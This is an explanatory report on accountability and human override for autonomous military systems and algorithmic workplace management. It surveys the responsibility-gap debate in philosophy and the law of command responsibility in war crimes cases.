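# Accountability and human override for autonomous systems in military command and management

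## What it means for a machine to make command decisions

An autonomous system, once activated, selects and carries out actions without further human input. A decision-support system proposes or ranks options, and a human must approve one before anything happens. Armed forces and companies now use both for work that officers and managers used to do, such as picking targets, sending out drones, drawing up shift schedules, rating staff and ending contracts. Much of this work belongs to command roles, which are positions in an army or a firm that set objectives, allocate resources or direct others. A machine makes a command decision when its output settles one of these matters and no person genuinely reconsiders it.

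Flying a drone and commanding one are different jobs, and machines are taking them over at different speeds. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts three to six people behind a single strike by a small piloted drone in the war in Ukraine, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software that steers the drone after its radio link fails replaces some of the pilot's skill, while software that merges the feeds, assigns targets and sets the moment of attack replaces the commander's judgment. CSIS argues that this second kind of software deserves the label "autonomous weapon" as much as any drone does. The analysis places the full handover in the future, "soon" in one passage and "eventually" in another.

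### When approval stops being a decision

A system that needs human approval for each action is formally distinct from one that doesn't, but the practical difference shrinks as the number of proposals grows. Suppose a reviewer, such as an officer clearing targets or a manager clearing dismissals, receives 300 proposals in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 96 seconds for each. If a proper check of the evidence takes ten minutes, the reviewer can check 48 proposals properly and approves the other 252 without a proper check. If 5% of the 300 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who picks the 48 at random and never errs in a check will catch, on average, two or three of the 15 wrong ones.

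A good reviewer would catch more errors by going straight to the proposals that look odd than by picking at random. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or miss what it fails to flag despite contrary evidence, makes reviewers catch fewer. Someone who has just seen 200 sound proposals in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one.

So for most of that shift the system works like an autonomous one with a short delay, whatever the manual calls it. Whether a system reaches this point depends on the time available per proposal divided by the time a real check takes, so no fixed number of proposals marks the threshold. Here the ratio is 96 seconds to 600, or 16%, which means the reviewer can actually examine at most 16% of the proposals.

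### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, engineers and lawyers usually describe a human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, chooses and acts. A human *in* the loop must approve each action. A human *on* the loop watches and can intervene. When humans are *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene in time.

The hardware often does not determine which of these categories applies. The Altius, a drone from the American weapons maker Anduril, can find and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, a person who supervises and can step in if something goes wrong. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision to strike or abort, which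 puts that operator in the loop. A design choice or a standing order can move the same aircraft from one category to the other.

The Israeli Harpy is an old example of a weapon that operates with humans out of the loop. From the early 1990s, it could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters without an operator choosing the particular radar. A disputed recent case is the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as an autonomous munition. Just Security reports that it can perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, but maintains that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that works out for itself how to reach a goal, from planning the route to choosing how to strike. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely. Part of the difference is probably that CSIS uses a stricter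 standard, since a weapon can select its own target without planning its own mission.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which category a system belongs to. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, and some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had attacked retreating forces with no link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this conclusion and says that a human performs the drone's strike missions.

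The workplace has close equivalents:

- In the loop: software ranks warehouse staff by output and drafts a dismissal letter, which has no effect until a manager signs it.
- On the loop: a scheduling program publishes next week's shifts by itself, and a supervisor can change them before Monday.
- Out of the loop: a delivery platform's software suspends a courier's account in the middle of an evening because the courier's rating has dropped below a threshold. Someone may restore the account on Thursday, but the evening's pay has gone.

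Official sources disagree about whether a supervised weapon is autonomous. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". It includes weapons with a supervising operator as a subclass. (In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive.) The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, instead equates the definition with "out of the loop" and treats supervised weapons as a contrasting category. The directive's classification is better for thinking about accountability. A supervised system is autonomous because it still selects and acts by itself. Whether the supervisor can really stop it is a separate question about override, meaning any human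 act that blocks, stops, changes or reverses a system's decision.

The directive's remaining category, the semi-autonomous weapon, corresponds roughly to a human in the loop. The match is inexact because the operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and one approval then covers several strikes. The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of such a group, and rules out a general class such as every tank of a given model.

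### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about machines and responsibility often go wrong because "responsibility" has several meanings. Suppose a faulty warehouse scanner drops some of its readings for a week. The software that rates workers counts the gaps as idle time and drafts a dismissal letter for the worker who carried the scanner. A manager signs the letter along with forty others.

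The scanner, the software's rule about gaps and the manager's signature all helped cause the dismissal. A machine can be responsible in this causal sense, as a storm can, because causing harm doesn't require a mind. The site director is responsible in another sense, because her role covers dismissals at the warehouse, whether or not she ever saw this letter.

It is harder to say whether anybody is blameworthy. The manager is the obvious candidate, but perhaps she had a minute per letter and no access to the scanner's logs. Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer punishment, and it may or may not require fault. In many countries the employer would owe the worker something for an unfair dismissal even if no individual at the company deserved blame.

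Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences if the decision was wrong. It usually comes with a role, so an organisation can assign it by memo, for example by making a site director accountable for every dismissal that the software proposes. Blameworthiness depends on what the director knew and what she could do, so a memo cannot assign it. Much of the dispute about autonomous systems is about whether accountability and liability, which institutions can assign, are enough when nobody is blameworthy.

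### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally held that a person is blameworthy for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what it would do. Both conditions come in degrees. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who noted that people tend to pardon what someone did under compulsion or out of ignorance. Ignorance is not an excuse, however, when the person could easily have found out and ought to have, as with an operator who skipped the training course.

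Just Security describes a scenario that tests both conditions. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones could search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, but the directive leaves it unclear whether the commander's approval still covers that. If a drone then hits an unlawful target, the commander will have had full control at the launch but perhaps none at the moment of the strike. He will have known about the formation at its original location, but not about the vehicle the drone attacked.

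The commander may still be to blame. Tanks under threat do scatter, and a commander who sends a swarm on a 20-minute-old sighting can foresee that. His blame would depend on how much he was obliged to foresee and how wrong a strike must go before it falls outside what he approved.

Automation also tends to split the two conditions between different people, so that no one person meets both. The reviewer with 96 seconds per proposal has control, since a refusal would stop the action, but knows little about the case. An engineer at the company that built the software may know precisely how often it mistakes one kind of vehicle for another, but has no say over a particular strike.

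### What is in use in late 2026

Most military systems involved in command decisions are still, at least officially, decision-support systems. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through battlefield software called Delta. Volunteers began Delta in 2016 as a digital map, and it now handles drone traffic, identification of friend and foe, and live video with AI analysis. Delta's nearest American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, according to CSIS. In the war in Iran, AI has already automated or advised on parts of the process that leads to a strike.

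In civilian life, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers is generally called algorithmic management. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms use software to offer jobs to drivers and set fares, warehouses measure output by the hour, and retail chains generate shift schedules from sales forecasts. Autonomy in the strict sense is less unusual here than in war, because a threshold and a rule are enough to suspend an account without human review.

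The most visible institutional change is the planned US Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer will lead the command, not a machine, as its name may suggest. Its headquarters will build up autonomous and robotic forces across the military because, in Hegseth's view, the existing system for buying weapons cannot keep pace with the technology. Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, are leading an interim effort, Project Agincourt, to prepare for the command.

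Two features of the plan matter for accountability. Military Times reports that the Pentagon will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat". Officers who use a weapon that is still being tested know less about how it will behave, and blame depends partly on what a person knew. The plan also moves buying decisions and money closer to front-line units, so more people will have helped choose any given system.

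The command does not exist yet. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, West and Strasiser issued a memo on 30 November that set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for a commander nominee and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The US has 11 combatant commands, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent writes that a new one requires authorisation by statute, but according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. On that view, the Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation.

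Funding is another obstacle. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the start-up funds depend on a budget bill whose passage is in doubt. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in the annual defence bill as shaky too. But U.S. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced in April that the regional command's own general had directed the creation of a smaller body with almost the same name.

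Decisions about a tank formation and about a courier's account raise the same three questions. The first is who answers for the decision when each person involved had only part of the control or part of the knowledge. The second is who can stop it, how many seconds they have, and what information they can use. The third is how to judge whether the decision was good, since its outcome does not reliably show how carefully it was made.

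## The responsibility gap: the argument and the replies

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does harm and it seems that someone should be blameworthy, but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Matthias named the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), using mostly civilian examples, including a lift, a medical program and a robot dog.

### Machines that learn on the job

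People normally blame the operator of a machine if it worked as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it didn't. According to Matthias, this is because responsibility depends on control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so whoever switches it on takes over control from the manufacturer, and responsibility with it. People are not to blame for what they cannot control. If a technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss.

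He then imagines that the vehicle learns. It films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by those records. If it now drives into a hole, the technician did not command it to go there. The programmer can truthfully say that the algorithm was sound and that the mistake came from data the vehicle gathered on Mars.

An adaptive lift in an office tower raises the same problem. It learns the building's traffic by trial and error, so it has to try bad options to find good ones. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will approach the shortest possible, but can't predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon.

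A human supervisor could take on the responsibility, but often there isn't one. Matthias mentions a program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer in places where no senior pathologist is available. A clinic that had a pathologist to check every diagnosis wouldn't need the program. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which no one can be held responsible under its traditional rules.

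The argument's weak step is the move from unpredictability to blamelessness. A manufacturer that can't predict a particular wait can still estimate how often its lifts strand someone. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they guarantee nothing about a single case, but people often blame each other for statistical risks. A driver who takes a blind bend too fast doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, but he is to blame if he does. Knowing the statistics doesn't make anyone blameworthy, however, for a risk that was reasonable to take. The argument therefore supports a narrower gap than Matthias claims, limited to harms from risks that everyone involved was right to take.

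### Sparrow's case against killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the gap to argue against a whole class of weapons. In his central case, an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error. The machine had full information and acted for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow asks whom to try instead, and his argument runs as follows:

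1. A just war requires that someone can fairly answer, morally and legally, for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't, because an autonomous machine makes choices that they neither controlled nor predicted.
3. The commander can't, because her orders influence the machine's choices without determining them.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use the weapon.

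The argument covers fewer weapons than the title suggests. Sparrow accepts that a missile which merely steers itself towards a target raises no new question of responsibility. He is concerned with machines he considers too autonomous for the people who launched them to be held responsible, but not developed enough to be held responsible themselves. He compares them to child soldiers, who can't grasp the moral weight of what they do, yet make real decisions that their commanders don't fully control.

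It is doubtful whether any current weapon falls in that region. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that it would be hard to find a fully autonomous weapon in successful use, and even a Harpy, which picks the radar emitter it attacks, hardly chooses its own ends. Sparrow was writing about where the technology was heading. He granted that having a human approve each strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to lead armies to stop requiring that approval. He also noted that a pilot who fires because software has labelled an aircraft hostile already relies on a decision the pilot did not make.

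### Must someone answer for every death in war?

Sparrow defends his first premise on two grounds. The first is respect, because killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The second is consequences, because courts can't prosecute war crimes without a defendant. He thinks anti-personnel mines violate the same principle, because nobody decides which particular person they kill.

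He also allows for accidents. The principle rules out a weapon only if its nature makes it "typically impossible" to identify who is responsible for the casualties. This could greatly weaken his conclusion, because a weapon would seem to be acceptable under the principle if someone was answerable for 99 of every 100 wrongful deaths it caused.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, attack the premise with the example of a bridge. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and floods. If it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, because building it stronger would have wasted resources that could do more good elsewhere. A system's tolerance level, in Simpson and Müller's terms, is how reliable it ought to be. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame for a resulting collapse, and so is a driver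 who takes a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge marked for five. If everyone has met the required standard, any deaths that still occur are tragic, but nobody is to blame for them.

They apply this to weapons with two conditions. Let *r1* be the risk of unjust death that an all-human force imposes on the other side's non-combatants, and *r2* the risk from a force that includes killer robots. The robots are acceptable in this respect only if *r2* is lower than *r1* and as low as is technologically feasible. The army could then be right to use the robots even though nobody would be to blame for some wrongful killings.

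One worry is that this trades some people's lives for others'. Simpson and Müller respond by imagining a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but a million people face five times their old risk for everyone else's benefit. Another policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million. Expected deaths fall to 10, and nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller reject the first kind of policy and claim that good killer robots resemble the second. The side that uses the robots takes its own soldiers out of danger, and the enemy's civilians are also safer, although they gain less.

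The comparison is fair only if it covers the whole war. Suppose a drone halves the risk to villagers from each patrol, and the army, which no longer loses soldiers, triples the number of patrols. The villagers then face one and a half times their old risk. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make governments too ready to fight, but they treat this as a separate objection. They also leave open whether *r2* will be lower than *r1*, and they recommend that governments test and license the weapons instead of banning them.

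Their reply does not answer Sparrow's point about respect, which casualty figures cannot refute. Sparrow weakens the point somewhat in a later paper, *Robots and respect*, where he concedes that its strongest version depends on seeing the robot as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, what respect requires is largely a matter of convention, though Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify a prohibition. A published response to him, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in the respect they show. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots, as they did to artillery. They may be right, but getting used to a practice does not show that the original discomfort was mistaken.

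The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can exist but denies that they are a serious problem. Champagne sets out this position in order to attack it in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025). Königs thinks the most serious worry is about incentives, since people who will never face blame have less reason to prevent harm. He answers that a real gap arises only where nobody was careless or malicious. A negligent manufacturer is still blameworthy however autonomous its product is, so manufacturers still have an incentive to take care.

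Champagne objects that the position is incoherent. He argues that responsibility is a good thing, so its absence must be bad, just as a calamity that bothers nobody isn't a calamity. But the absence of responsibility isn't always bad. Nobody was to blame for the vehicle lost in the Martian sandstorm, and that wasn't scandalous. Champagne's better point is that careful engineering can't rule out misbehaviour by a machine that really makes its own decisions. But he means autonomy in a "free-will-like" sense, and he says nobody has built such a robot yet. For the machines that exist, Königs's argument seems stronger.

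Sparrow's premise is about killing and doesn't apply neatly to an office. A company can reinstate a worker whom its software wrongly dismissed and pay her lost wages, even if nobody there deserved blame, but an army can't undo the deaths of the soldiers in the column.

### The programmer and the commander

The dispute about programmers is fairly small. Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers are to blame. He argues that a careful team may not be, either because it told the buyers about a weakness and they took on the risk, or because the machine learned things the team never taught it. He compares such a team to the parents of grown children. Simpson and Müller would ask whether the team met the tolerance level, which gives the same answer in most cases.

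The commander is harder to rule out as the person responsible. Sparrow admits that a gunner is responsible for a shell that lands in the wrong place, because the gunner accepted that risk by firing. A commander would be responsible in the same way for a weapon that was only sometimes unpredictable. But Sparrow thinks an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its own targets, and the more the choice belongs to the machine, the less fair it is to punish the commander for it.

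Simpson and Müller use his own analogy against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and it seems obvious that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who hands a car to an unsupervised learner is likewise responsible for the crash, even if the learner could almost drive. This argument is persuasive where handing over the weapon was itself reckless. It is less persuasive for a robot that kills fewer innocent people than soldiers would, because then it might have been reckless *not* to send the robot. Simpson and Müller need their separate argument about tolerance levels for those cases.

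Another reply is that Sparrow asks for too much control. Commanders don't move the hands of their human subordinates either. On this view, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where she gave the order and wouldn't happen if she withheld it. She may not control which person a drone hits, but she does control whether anyone in the area runs the risk of a mistake, provided she had a real choice and keeping the drone on the ground carried no such risk. This supports holding her responsible for imposing the risk, which is less than responsibility for the particular death.

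Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that limits set before deployment can give a commander enough control even if nobody can reach the machine afterwards. He gives the example of a smart thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels. One day the owner wears a thick sweater to work, so the thermostat cools the office, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood thinks the owner still controls the thermostat, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning, and that forgetting about the colleague was the owner's own failure.

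Wood calls a system of this kind "will-extending", roughly because it carries out what its user decided, and contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems. For a weapon, the commander would decide the permitted area, the kinds of target and similar limits. Miller likewise argues that unpredictability need not rule out using weapons, even those that teach themselves, under some restricted conditions.

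This answers Sparrow on control, at least for weapons that stay within limits a person chose. But the thermostat's owner knew that his colleague was coming. If he had had no way of knowing, he would have had just as much control and wouldn't be to blame. Control before launch therefore shifts the argument to the other condition of blame, which is knowledge. A commander who sets careful limits and then meets something that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed has a good excuse, and a better thermostat wouldn't change that. (Criminal law has its own tests for what a superior should have known.)

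### Could the machine take the blame?

Sparrow's fourth premise rests on the idea that anyone morally responsible for a wrong is a suitable target for blame, and so for punishment. It must therefore at least be possible to punish them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow considers whether an army could punish a robot by docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. He doubts that any of these would be punishment, because punishment is supposed to make the wrongdoer suffer, and nobody would feel sorry for a robot that later turned out to be innocent.

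Punishment may not require suffering. It can also be seen as a way of telling people that what they did was wrong, which requires that they can understand the message. Sparrow himself relies on this view when he says that child soldiers, who can suffer, are not proper objects of punishment because they don't see the connection between the penalty and the crime. Current machines can't be punished on either account. Engineers can retrain a drone to behave better after a bad strike, but that repairs the drone rather than punishing it. Sparrow also points out that if someone did build a robot that could suffer and understand, its destruction would matter morally as a soldier's death does, which removes much of the reason for sending it.

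Companies are a counterexample, because they have no feelings and yet courts fine them and the public blames them. Some philosophers explain this by group agency, the idea that an organisation can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. Imagine three officers who must decide whether a strike is lawful. They vote separately on whether the target is military and whether the area is free of civilians, and they order the strike if a majority votes yes on each question. The first officer votes yes on both. The second votes no only on whether the area is clear, and the third votes no only on whether the target is military. Each question gets two yes votes, so the panel orders the strike, although two of its members think it unlawful. The decision can therefore be attributed to the panel in a way that it can't be attributed to any majority of its members.

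The philosopher Christian List has compared AI systems with organisations such as companies. Both can be agents without being human, and the ways societies hold organisations to account might extend to machines. A law could, for instance, require an autonomous system to have its own insurance fund, which would help pay victims, and a duty to change its procedures after a failure. But a fine works on a company because people inside it lose money or status and then act differently, and a drone has no members who would respond in this way. Treating the machine like an organisation would give a claimant a party to sue, but the resentment people feel after an atrocity would still have no fitting target.

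### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could volunteer to answer for whatever the machines do in exchange for the prestige of a high office. The officer would need no causal link to a particular killing beyond this agreement. This would at least partly answer Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because the officer knew the terms, but not fully if refusing them meant the end of a career.

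The proposal works well for duties. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend doesn't, and an officer who signs a similar undertaking could owe an explanation, a resignation or a pension. But the guarantor has not defaulted, and the officer's signature, like the memo that makes a site director accountable for dismissals, assigns duties and not blame. If signing could make an officer deserve blame for a killing she had no way to foresee, an innocent volunteer could become guilty of a stranger's murder by signing a form.

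An officer can be wrong to sign for a weapon. If she agrees to answer for it without asking how it performed in tests, she deserves blame for her carelessness, though she would be equally to blame for not asking if she had never signed. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores "advance control directives", instructions that commanders draw up before deployment, as a basis for taking on moral and legal responsibility. If preparing a directive forces the commander to find out what the system does, it closes some of the gap by giving her the knowledge that blame requires.

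Kiener, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether people can take responsibility just by saying so, much as they can give permission just by consenting. He argues that people can make themselves answerable for a harm in this way, even after it has happened, but that a commander cannot make herself liable to blame for it. A general who tells the families of the dead "I will answer for this" takes on an obligation to them. This seems right, and it gives relatives one of the things Sparrow thought they were owed, though it doesn't provide anyone to blame for the deaths.

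### Several gaps, no gap, or a welcome one

Much of this disagreement comes from treating responsibility as one thing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there is a set of problems and distinguish four:

- A culpability gap, where nobody is a fair target of blame. This is the gap that Matthias and Sparrow had in mind.
- A moral accountability gap, where people can't explain to one another why they acted as they did, because they relied on a system that they don't understand.
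- A public accountability gap, where citizens can't get an explanation from an official body that used such a system.
- An active responsibility gap, where the people who build and use a system don't know or don't care enough about their duties to prevent harm.

The distinction helps because the gaps have different remedies. Better records can close a public accountability gap but not a culpability gap, while training may close an active responsibility gap before anyone gets hurt. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept defective and replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". These labels reflect the two conditions of blame, knowledge and control.

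According to Champagne, Tigard denies that the problem exists. The denial is most plausible if one remembers that "responsible" has several meanings. After almost any accident with a machine, someone can explain what happened, someone can pay and someone can fix it, so it may be an exaggeration to call the situation a gap because no one can be blamed. *Responsibility gaps and technology* similarly attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology. But blame matters a great deal to the relatives of people killed after surrendering, and the fact that other kinds of responsibility remain doesn't show that nothing is missing.

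John Danaher takes nearly the opposite view and argues that some gaps are welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody. A hospital manager with one ventilator and two patients will live with her decision for years, and the family of the patient who dies may never forgive her. If a machine decides, nobody has to bear that. This relief is a real benefit, but it also gives commanders a reason to hand over choices they should make themselves. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical danger in military AI is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. A commander who can hand over tragic choices can also call an ordinary choice tragic to avoid making it. Danaher's argument therefore needs a way to tell the two apart that the commander doesn't control.

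### A surrender signal nobody foresaw

In an invented case, an army sends a patrol drone along an empty strip of border, with humans out of the loop and orders to attack only armed soldiers. The designers trained it to recognise white flags, raised hands and discarded rifles, and independent testers staged several hundred surrenders. Four enemy soldiers hold up silver survival blankets, which their unit has just adopted as a sign of surrender. The software classifies the blankets as camouflage against heat sensors, and the drone kills all four. The designers, testers and commander could not have learned of the signal through any reasonable inquiry.

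Matthias would find a responsibility gap here, most clearly if the drone had changed its own criteria for recognising camouflage during earlier patrols. Sparrow might not, because the column in his example died when a machine understood the situation and chose to kill, whereas this drone made a mistake, and he accepts that a commander is responsible for a stray shell. The drone would have to be far more autonomous before he would say that nobody can fairly be held responsible and that it should never have flown. Under Wood's argument, the commander is also accountable, because she chose the strip and the targets and controlled the deployment. But her ignorance was innocent, so it is hard to see what she deserves blame for.

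Simpson and Müller would want figures. Suppose human patrols wrongly kill 3 of every 1,000 soldiers who try to surrender, and the drone kills 1 in 1,000. The drone then meets their first condition. But if a 30-second pause before each attack would have cut the drone's rate to 1 in 2,000 with little drawback, the risk wasn't as low as was feasible. Whoever left out the pause, or licensed the drone without it, is then to blame for running an avoidable risk. If no such improvement was available, the four deaths are nobody's fault. Königs could accept that result calmly, since nobody was careless, but Champagne could not, and would want the people who released the drone to have agreed beforehand to bear real consequences.

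If the commander had signed the kind of agreement Champagne and Tonkens describe, she would have to take the penalty, whether or not she deserved it. Without one, she could still make herself answerable to the families, as Kiener suggests. Under List's comparison, the families could claim against the drone's own insurance fund if the law had set one up. Tigard could argue that the payment, the explanation and the repair leave nothing more to want. Of the four gaps, the culpability gap stays open. The army can close the public one by releasing the drone's records, and the moral one if its engineers can work out why silver blankets looked like camouflage. Whether there was an active responsibility gap depends on whether anyone was assigned to watch for new surrender signals. Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome any of this, because killing the four soldiers wasn't a tragic choice between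 duties.

Most of the puzzle disappears once the army learns what happened. If the same drone flies the next week with the same software and kills a second group under silver blankets, the people who read the first report and sent the drone out anyway had both the control and the knowledge that blame requires. An army can use the excuse that nobody foresaw the signal only once, and only if it investigates its drone's strikes, because an army that doesn't investigate could and should have found out.

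## Command responsibility and the law of war crimes

A commander who sends out a drone she knows is faulty may deserve blame, but a court can convict her only if her conduct fits the definition of a crime. War crimes are serious breaches of the law of armed conflict for which a court can punish an individual. Prosecutors have two main ways to pursue an officer who did not personally kill anyone. They can use command responsibility, the doctrine that makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, or they can charge the officer directly for ordering or launching the attack.

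### From Yamashita to Bemba

The modern doctrine goes back to General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops killed many thousands of civilians, a large number of them in Manila. Yamashita's lawyers argued that American attacks had wrecked his communications and that he had not ordered or known of the killings. An American military commission still convicted him in 1945, and the US Army hanged him the next year. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, treats the trial as a turning point because commanders could now be held responsible for crimes they failed to prevent as well as those they ordered. But the commission never made clear what Yamashita had to know to be guilty, and much of the later law is an attempt to settle that question.

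Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a superior is responsible if he knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to stop or punish it. Article 87 sets out commanders' day-to-day duties, such as making sure that their troops know the rules. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, notes that the country supports many of the provisions as customary law, meaning rules that bind states without a treaty, or as long-standing American practice. According to *Duty of commanders*, a commander can breach the duties in these articles even if the same conduct is not a war crime that an international court could try.

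The most detailed version is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC). It has three main elements:

- **Effective control.** The superior must have real power over the people who commit the crimes, and the crimes must result from a failure to use that power properly. Higher rank alone is not enough.
- **Knowledge.** A military commander must have known, or "should have known", that the forces were committing crimes or about to. A civilian superior must have known, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" it.
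- **Failure to act.** The superior did not do everything necessary and reasonable that he or she could have done to stop the crimes, punish them or have the authorities investigate.

The knowledge test makes military commanders easier to convict than civilian superiors. Suppose a colonel sets up no system for reporting abuses, so he never hears that his men are shooting prisoners. He may be guilty, because a competent officer would have found out. A civilian minister in charge of a police force who also fails to set one up probably isn't guilty, because he had no information to disregard.

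Other courts have been stricter with prosecutors. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read the words "had reason to know" in its statute as "should have known". Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) recount in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that the appeal judges rejected that reading and held that a superior was liable only if information that put him on notice was actually available to him. Under that test, the colonel without a reporting system might be acquitted. Malik and colleagues point out that the drafters of Article 28 deliberately chose a broader standard for military commanders.

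The ICC's most important case on Article 28 ended in an acquittal. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002, where they murdered, raped and looted. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that many of the specific crimes he was convicted of were outside the charges, and that the trial judges had been wrong to find that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. He had set up inquiries, and a court-martial had tried some of his soldiers for looting. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it was for him to investigate troops in a foreign country from a distance, and had relied too much on hindsight in judging what he could have done.

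A commander of autonomous weapons could try a defence similar to Bemba's, since she usually can't inspect or repair the software from a field headquarters. It would help her less than it helped him, because she can normally stop using the weapon.

### A machine commits no crime

Command responsibility applies only if someone under the commander's control commits a crime. A crime normally consists of an outward act and a mental element, such as an intention to kill civilians. A drone that kills a family by mistake performs something like the outward act, but it has no intention or guilty knowledge. If none of the people who built or launched it had the required state of mind either, there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

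Nearly all scholars accept this, according to Heller (2023), a professor of international law who defends autonomous weapons against calls for a ban. He names Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias as exceptions, because they think such weapons can have a guilty mind.

Zamani puts more weight on control, arguing that when humans are out of the loop, it becomes nearly impossible to show that the commander had effective control. This seems a smaller difficulty, because an officer can ground a fleet of drones more reliably than restrain an angry platoon. But even perfect control would not help the prosecutor, because no subordinate would have committed a crime.

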